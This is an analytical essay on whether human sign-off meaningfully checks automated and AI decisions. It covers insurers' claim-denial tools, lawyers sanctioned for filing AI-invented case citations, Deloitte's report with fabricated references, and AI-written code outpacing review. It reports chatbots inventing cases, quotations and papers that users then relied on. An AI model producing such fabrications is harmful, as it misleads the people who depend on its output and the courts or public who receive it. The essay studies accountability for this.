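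Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these letters about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, although the test had found the deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records contained no earlier evidence of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients take an appeal that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

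Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer public reply, Cigna describes the system as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all the claims it handles. It also says that patients have already been treated when a claim is refused, that their physician can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and that providers in its network should not bill them for a refused service. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

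Much of this is about the harm refusals do, which may well be less than their number suggests. It does not explain what a doctor can do in 1.2 seconds. Cigna says that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, but it does not say how long they take or how many of those claims they decide to pay.

The reply also denies that PxDx involves algorithms or AI, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that it is not an "algorithm". A rule that sorts claims by their codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is probably right that it is not AI in the modern sense. The distinction makes little difference to human review, since a doctor can sign a list without reading it, whatever software produced it.

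Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether their account is true. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He let only three of the six patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. These claims went ahead because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, by which time Cigna had disclosed nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

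### The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is closer to what people now call AI. It compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews such stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

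The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate because more than 90% of appeals against refusals succeeded, and that patients who won often received another refusal straight away. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites earlier STAT reporting that naviHealth's internal target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

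UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stay. They can approve more care but cannot refuse it. A coordinator who is unsure whether care is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reads the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home, such as by arranging home care, and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility.

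Even if all of this is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage. A doctor can refuse further care only when a case reaches her, and the prediction helps determine when the coordinator reviews it. If coordinators also had to meet the 1% target, they would have a reason to refer patients around the predicted date. The tool could then influence how long patients stayed even if every doctor judged each file conscientiously.

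In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to proceed. He had to assume the allegations were true at this stage, so the ruling confirms none of them. He dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans. The other two, both contract claims, survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. Both insurers are therefore defending claims that rest largely on their own commitment to human review. An insurer that had made no such commitment might have been harder to sue.

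In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much more about nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool, and how it evaluated and disciplined the people who recommend care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. Elkins left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but she cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealth brought in a new reviewing company and a new tool at the same time, so the increase does not show the effect of the tool alone.

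UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. These dates may slip, since the *Minute Entry* (2026) for a hearing on 1 September records that Elkins extended an earlier deadline.

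### Telling approval from judgement

A medical director's signature is a formal approval, but it is also a judgement only if her decision depended on what she found in the case file. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has not made a judgement, because she would have signed it whatever the file contained.

*Humanwashing* is about organisations that blur this difference. The word, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language such as "human in the loop" that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what the evidence is, including how often people override the AI. It also notes that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can gain a legal advantage by adding a person who changes nothing. American insurers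 have a similar incentive, because state laws require a doctor's review.

The criticism fits PxDx as ProPublica describes it, but fits nH Predict only if the plaintiffs are right. To find out whether a reviewer exercises judgement, an outsider such as a regulator could measure five things:

- the time she spends on each case
- how often she disagrees with the software
- whether she has access to the file and opens it
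- whether she is free to refuse to sign
- how often appeals reverse her decisions

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, and nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But an average can hide a few real reviews. If a doctor spends five minutes each on two claims out of a thousand and 0.6 seconds on each of the rest, she still averages 1.2 seconds. A quick decision may also be reasonable when the only question is whether two codes match. Long reviews are weak evidence of judgement too, since a doctor can leave a file open while she does something else.

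A doctor who almost never disagrees with the software may be signing blindly, or the software may almost always be right. Even a doctor who overturns some decisions may not be reviewing them carefully. If the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overturn 2% of its decisions, but so would someone who picked 2% at random. A regulator could learn more by planting claims that the insurer should pay among those flagged for denial and counting how many the doctors approve.

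Computer logs can show whether a doctor opened a file, but not whether she thought about it. The second Cigna doctor in van Terheyden's case cited van Terheyden's records and still reached a conclusion that made little sense, since a patient can hardly document a deficiency before being tested for it. The file may also lack information the doctor needs.

Freedom to refuse is harder to measure because it depends on what happens to people who use it. A written policy may give doctors complete discretion while their managers reward speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, which could have put pressure on them even without a bonus for denials. If no doctors have been disciplined for disagreeing, it could be because they can disagree safely or because nobody dares to. An outsider who interviewed only doctors might also miss pressure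 on other staff. At UnitedHealth, the alleged pressure fell on staff who, by the company's account, cannot deny care at all.

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from reversals on appeal. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and suggests that some of the plaintiffs' data describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

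Suppose the plaintiffs' figures are correct. If a share *p* of refusals goes to appeal, and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, then *pr* of all refusals were wrong for certain and *p*(1 − *r*) were right for certain (assuming that appeals always reach the correct answer). Nothing is known about the rest, so the true error rate lies somewhere between

*pr* and 1 − *p*(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.002 and *r* = 0.9, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Potter also reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed against about 12% of refused requests and won more than 80% of those appeals. If they won exactly 80%, the range is 9.6% to 97.6%. That is still very wide, but even the lower end would mean about 300,000 wrong refusals out of 3.2 million.

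Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate may exaggerate how often the insurer was wrong. An appeal can also succeed because the patient sends documents that the first doctor never had. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth pays any claim that gets close to the end of the appeals process, which would raise the reversal rate without anyone finding a mistake. A low reversal rate would not show that the denials were correct if the people who hear the appeals apply the same rule as the software.

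The measures are much more informative together. For PxDx, the review times, the unopened files and the financial reasoning behind the system all suggest that doctors exercised almost no judgement, and an innocent explanation for one would not explain the others. The evidence on nH Predict is thinner because UnitedHealth says its doctors have the file and the authority to decide, but does not say how long they take or how often they approve care beyond the predicted date.

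### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or another software tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The law covers any software tool, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not AI.

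The law requires doctors to look at the patient's history before signing, so it regulates the quality of review to some extent. But it sets no minimum review time and no test of whether reviewers catch mistakes, so enforcement depends on regulators examining how an insurer works in practice. It also forbids a tool to base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, which seems to be a response to systems such as nH Predict. But a state probably cannot impose that rule on Medicare Advantage plans under Tunheim's reading of the Medicare Act. The refusals in both lawsuits came before the law took effect, so neither case will show how well it works.

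Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial began in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI to help with advance review of requests for certain services in traditional Medicare, where such review used to be rare, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. That requirement mainly guarantees that a qualified person is involved. The trial's payment rules affect the quality of the review more directly. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more, but Medicare also adjusts their payments for measured quality. A clinician could have the file, enough time and the right licence, and still work for a company that earns more when she agrees with a refusal.

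## Lawyers and consultants who signed documents drafted by AI

The patients in both insurance lawsuits are suing the companies, not the doctors who signed the refusals, but a lawyer who signs a court filing is personally answerable for it. Court filings are therefore a good test of the answerability argument. When an AI has invented part of a filing, the judge usually finds out who wrote it, who signed it and what each of them did to check it.

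### The signature in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then to provide cases, then to provide more, and ChatGPT made up the cases it gave him.

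Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing in March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar. He had not looked up any of the cases or asked Schwartz about his research, because they had worked together for more than 25 years and he trusted Schwartz.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find them either, and ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success. He still compiled ChatGPT's excerpts into an affidavit, and LoDuca signed that too. Reading the first few paragraphs should have alarmed them, because *Varghese* starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

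In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer who signs or files a document, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The signature is therefore partly a statement about what the signer did beforehand, and a lawyer who researches a question properly and still gets it wrong has not broken the rule.

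LoDuca broke the rule by making no inquiry at all. Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, and a judge in his court who does that must find bad faith before imposing them. He reasoned that a poor inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing without any inquiry was an act of bad faith. The lawyers' later conduct also counted against them. LoDuca obtained extra time by claiming to be on holiday when Schwartz was the one away, and Schwartz described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research when it had supplied all of his substantive arguments. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what happened soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

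Castel saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, just as they use junior colleagues and databases. But Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for checking what they file, and it allows a court to punish lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case. ChatGPT is none of these, and it did not certify the filing. Holding the lawyers responsible also makes practical sense, because OpenAI could make its chatbot invent fewer cases in general, but only Schwartz and LoDuca could have looked up the cases in this filing before it reached the judge.

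Unlike the caseworker in the housing office, LoDuca could have looked up the cases and was free not to sign, and the second time he had a court order that specified exactly what to check. He was therefore not a moral crumple zone. Schwartz's trust in ChatGPT, even after a failed search, looks like automation bias, but LoDuca trusted a colleague, as lawyers did long before AI.

The Supreme Court had dealt with that kind of trust in 1989, when a firm challenged a penalty for a forgery claim that its lawyer had not properly investigated. Justice Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, held that a signer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or partner, because his signature means he has applied his own judgement. He concluded that courts could punish only the signer, not the firm, since the message of the rule was that filing is "not a 'team effort'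 but in the last analysis yours alone". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that a firm will monitor its lawyers better if it can be fined too, and that a signer may take more care if his mistake also costs his firm. A 1993 amendment largely adopted Marshall's view. Firms now share responsibility for a violation except in exceptional circumstances, which is why Mata's lawyers did not bear the penalty alone.

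### Colleagues, supervisors and firms

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases together. One concerned Frederick Ayinde, who had asked the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority for housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, drafted and signed the legal grounds on behalf of a law centre, where a solicitor was supervising a paralegal on the case. In them she cited fictitious cases and wrongly stated that the council had a duty, rather than a power, to house him during the review. According to Mondaq, a judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. She said she might have searched on Google or Safari and relied on AI-generated summaries of the results. If so, she may have used AI without realising it.

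In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun, who was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank, did the legal research himself using AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the resulting authorities before the court without checking them. Bristows' *Divisional Court delivers stark warning on AI use* reports that 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and that many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

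Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, held that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did the research, just as he must check a trainee's work. But he is in contempt of court only if he knew the material was false, or at least did not honestly believe it was true, so negligence is not enough. The court started no contempt proceedings against either lawyer, but it referred the solicitors in both cases to their regulator, as Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA* describes. Sharp also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, who had not signed the documents, to take practical measures against misuse, and warned that courts would in future ask whether they had done so.

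Seven weeks later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama punished a supervisor for letting his name appear on filings he had not checked. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not read the other, but his name appeared on both. The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations.

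Three experienced lawyers failed to do a check that would have taken one of them a few minutes, partly because of how the firm worked. Drafts went from junior to senior lawyers for review, so nobody was responsible for checking what a senior lawyer added. Cranford said he did not normally check his supervisors' citations, and Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

Judge Anna Manasco used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, because the motions were about the exchange of evidence before trial and Rule 11 does not cover such motions. To use that power, she had to find bad faith or something equivalent. She found it in all three lawyers, removed them from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they were working on.

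Butler Snow pointed out that real precedents supported the same legal arguments, but Manasco gave the lawyers no credit for this, calling it "a stroke of pure luck". The lack of checking may have done little harm on the competence argument, since the motions stated the law correctly, but it was serious on the answerability argument because nobody at the firm could give the court a reason to believe what they had signed.

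Manasco released without punishment two lawyers whose names were on the motions, an associate who had only received copies of the drafts and a lawyer whom Cranford had listed by mistake. She also released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. In another Alabama case, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025), the judge reprimanded a former senior counsel at a large firm but did not sanction the firm. However, Manasco cites a California ruling from May 2025 that ordered a plaintiff's law firms to pay $31,100 in fees and costs.

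Courts also differ over lawyers who sign documents someone else wrote. Manasco cites judges in Wyoming and Florida who sanctioned lawyers who had no part in the drafting. In a more recent case in Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing the third lawyer seems fair, given how little time there was to check the brief, but if courts reliably excuse lawyers who receive drafts late, firms will have a reason to delay sending them to local counsel.

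Some other recent penalties have been much heavier than the one in *Mata*. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Unlike a fine paid to the court, this payment compensated the people who had done the checking. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

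Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, describes a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides of a case. This is worrying because courts rely heavily on opposing lawyers to catch false citations, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata* and the prisoner's lawyers did in Alabama. If both sides rely on unchecked AI, they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes, and the judge may be the only person left to do it.

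Lawyers who use specialist legal tools still need to check the output. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better. *Handling Hallucinations* also notes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The change makes explicit a check that Rule 11 already implies.

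### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

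Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and alerted journalists. When the department received a journalist's questions, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, forwarded them to Deloitte and asked for a reply by the end of the day. The Department of Finance also asked the firm for an explanation after the *Australian Financial Review* covered the story in August.

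The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version on 3 October. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which understates them, because they included removing words that a court never wrote. The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund* reports that the department had licensed this tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. The department may therefore have been in a position to know about the AI, although providing a tool is different from approving how somebody uses it. The page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) records further corrections in February 2026.

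Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. CFO Dive puts the refund at just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter on behalf of the whole Australian firm. The letterhead carries a notice that a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability. Such schemes cap the damages a client can recover.

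Deloitte was responsible because it had made the contract. The department had paid for a sound report and could ask for money back without finding out which employee had used the AI or who should have checked the footnotes. Deloitte could decide for itself whether to discipline the people involved.

### A personal duty and a duty of the firm

The signature rule and a contract can both make somebody accountable for AI-drafted work. The signature rule places the duty on a named person, who cannot pass it on, while a contract places it on the firm, which can divide the work among its staff as it likes.

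A personal duty makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Castel and Manasco could question the signers, and learned that LoDuca had read only for style and that Cranford never checked his supervisors' citations. The department received a refund and an apology, but the public learned much less about how the fake papers got into the report. A personal duty can also help a junior employee in Cranford's position, who can tell his boss that he has to check a citation because his own name is on the filing. An employee has no such excuse for seeming to doubt his boss if the firm carries all the responsibility.

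A firm, however, controls things the signer does not, such as how many hours he has for each filing and which databases he can use. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm's subscription covered few federal cases, and the firm had expanded it by the time Castel ruled. If the law punished only signers, a firm could overwork them and let them take the blame, which would make them moral crumple zones. A firm can also usually pay for more of the damage than the signer can.

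The A$97,000 refund may still be too small to change Deloitte's behaviour. Losing that much would hurt most individuals, but Fortune notes that Deloitte planned to invest $3 billion in generative AI by the 2030 financial year. Bad publicity probably hurt the firm more than the refund did. Disqualification and referral to the bar, by contrast, threaten a lawyer's livelihood.

The two duties also protect different people. A contract gives rights mainly to the client, who may prefer to settle quietly. Jobseekers had an interest in a sound review of the penalty system but were not parties to the contract, and the errors came to light only because an outside academic read the references. A lawyer also owes a duty to the court, so a judge can punish him even if the client is satisfied. In Alabama, Manasco removed Lunsford as counsel even though the state's Attorney General still wanted him.

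A firm's written policy can matter more under the signature rule than under a contract. Manasco released Butler Snow because it had taken reasonable precautions, whereas a client who receives a defective report may want its money back however good the firm's policy was. Her approach is fair to a firm that tried to prevent the problem, and Butler Snow went on to pay for an expensive audit. But if every firm with a policy escapes punishment, firms have more reason to write policies than to check whether anyone follows them. Butler Snow's policy required permission from a practice group leader. Lunsford, who led the group, had never received a request, but he could not tell from this what Reeves was doing.

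Marshall was right that the two duties are compatible, and Rule 11 now combines them. Clients could combine them in consulting by requiring a named partner to certify that he had checked the sources, while the firm remained liable for the result. The partner could still sign without checking, as LoDuca did, but the requirement would settle in advance who had to check, whereas if nobody signs, only the organisation is liable.

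### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It listed 212 cases in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 1,545 in June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database grew by about 29 cases a week between July 2025 and June 2026, and by about 35 a week between June and October 2026.

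These figures suggest that sanctions have failed. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025), a programmer, wrote that he had been naive to expect the publicity around *Mata* to warn lawyers off. Manasco reviewed many earlier rulings, most of which imposed fines of $5,000 or less, and wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Sharp also thought that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

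But lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than their errors. The number of recorded cases is roughly

AI-assisted filings × share with a fake that the signer missed × share of those that a court identifies.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain fabricated material, and courts identify half of those. That gives 100 cases. If lawyers file 200,000 such documents a few years later, 0.5% contain fabricated material, and courts still identify half, there are 500 cases. The number of cases has risen fivefold, although the share of documents with fabricated material has fallen to a quarter of what it was. A growing list of cases is therefore not enough to determine whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing such documents.

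Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. It was not meant to measure an error rate, and it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and filings in which AI caused no trouble. The parties can include people without a lawyer, whom the threat of professional discipline cannot deter. The growth in recorded cases also partly reflects how hard opponents, judges and Charlotin have looked for them.

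Butler Snow's audit is rare in also counting filings without fabricated citations. An outside law firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved and found no further fabrications. This suggests that the team, which had filed two motions with fabricated citations, did not do so routinely. But the filings came from one team and went back to April 2023, and many of them may have involved no AI. Even if they had been a random sample of AI-assisted filings, finding no fabrications in 330 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, 200,000 filings would include 1,800 with fabricated citations.

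To find out whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing AI-generated errors, researchers would need to draw random samples of filings from before and after the main rulings, look up every citation, and identify which filings involved AI, counting lawyers separately from people who represent themselves. They would also need to separate the effect of sanctions from that of better software, for example by comparing courts that began to disqualify lawyers at different times. If errors per AI-assisted filing fell faster where penalties had become harsher, that would be good evidence of deterrence, but an equal fall everywhere would more likely be due to better AI.

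A penalty can also deter only people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he did not think ChatGPT could invent cases, so the threat of a fine could hardly have made him suspicious. *Mata* probably made more people aware that it can. Reeves knew his firm's rules and broke them, but Cranford did not know there was any AI output to check. A compulsory check of every citation would probably prevent more errors by someone like Cranford than a larger fine would.

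Software can do much of that check without a lawyer by looking up whether each cited case exists, and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker for this purpose. A court could run such a program on every filing, which would catch many fakes early and produce the missing data on error rates. The rest of the work would be harder to automate. Many of the real authorities in Al-Haroun's case did not support the arguments that cited them, and somebody had to read them to discover that.

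## Software companies where AI writes code and engineers approve it

Software companies already automate much of their checking, and they have a lot of AI-written code to check. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on Anthropic's October securities filing. Infobae reports from the same filing that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in such figures, and more code is not necessarily more useful. But nobody can read 45 times as much code in a day, so people must either read a smaller share of it or have something else check it.

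### How engineers review code

An engineer who wants to change a program usually edits a copy rather than the live version. She submits the result as a *pull request*, a proposed change that shows every line she has added or removed. Automated tests then give the program an input and compare its output with the right answer. A colleague reads the proposal, asks for improvements if necessary, and approves it. The engineer merges the change into the shared code, and the company releases it to users. If it causes trouble, someone can *revert* it, which restores the old lines.

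A test for the housing office's software might supply three ordinary payslips and a one-off payment of back wages, then check that the program calculates the correct monthly income. That test would have caught the error before any family received a letter.

The code reviewer is a human in the loop, and she is better placed than the caseworker because she can see the whole change, run it herself and ask for a different one. But she may lack time. Suppose a team can spend 20 hours a day, or 1,200 minutes, on review. With 50 changes a day, each gets 24 minutes. If AI doubles the number of changes to 100 and the team gains no reviewers, each gets 12. The team could keep spending 24 minutes on each, but the queue would grow by 50 changes a day. It could also give the 20 riskiest changes 36 minutes each and the other 80 six minutes each, or let half of all changes through without human review.

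### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized, anonymous software firm that faced this problem. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

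AI may not explain the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output by about half. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and some stricter methods gave smaller estimates. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

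Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests the firm handled in early 2025, these figures give roughly the following numbers:

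| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. A reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment, but reviewers had much less time for careful reading. For the example team with 20 hours a day, going from 50 changes of 35 lines to 100 changes of 61 lines would cut the time available from about 41 seconds a line to about 12.

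The firm kept up by merging more changes without a written comment from a human reviewer. Among changes that did receive one, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. Across all merged changes, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because of this shift. Towards the end of the study, the firm was merging some changes with only an AI's review and automatic approval.

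Even so, He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is awkward for the competence argument, at least for the version in which a person has to read every change. But the human review that the firm gave up may never have caught many faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones. The firm made both changes during the same period, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Reverts are also a crude measure of quality, because they miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that is gradually becoming harder to maintain. If the share of changes that are reverted stays level while the number of changes triples, the number of reverts triples too, which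 matters to customers who experience each failure.

### Much more code, few more releases

Developers can merge many more changes without releasing much more to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, together increased coding activity by 180%. But developers who used them started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. For agents that write code alongside the developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

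Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the weak-link hypothesis, on which the steps that still depend on people hold back the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one they replace each other fairly easily. In a standard production function that gives the two equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that

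output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI and people each start with one unit of effort, doubling the AI's effort raises output by 21%. Unless people also did more, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% from the starting point. The equal weights are only for illustration, but different weights would change this limit, not remove it.

The GitHub results are consistent with review holding back releases, but the limiting step could also be testing, deciding what to build or finding people who want it. Some teams may also have made their releases bigger instead of more frequent, since a release can bundle any number of changes. The study of the single firm is better evidence about review because it includes data on the reviewers' workload and the queue. It shows that review can become a bottleneck and that a company can relieve it within months by reviewing less. It does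 not measure what customers received, so the firm may have merged twice as many changes without giving customers twice as much useful software.

Companies that count merged changes or completed reviews may miss this difference. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls such measures deeply flawed and warns that they can do harm when used as targets, though he says they have so far correlated well with the results that matter. A target for completed reviews would be especially easy to meet, because engineers could approve changes without reading them.

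### Amazon's outages and the disputed approval rule

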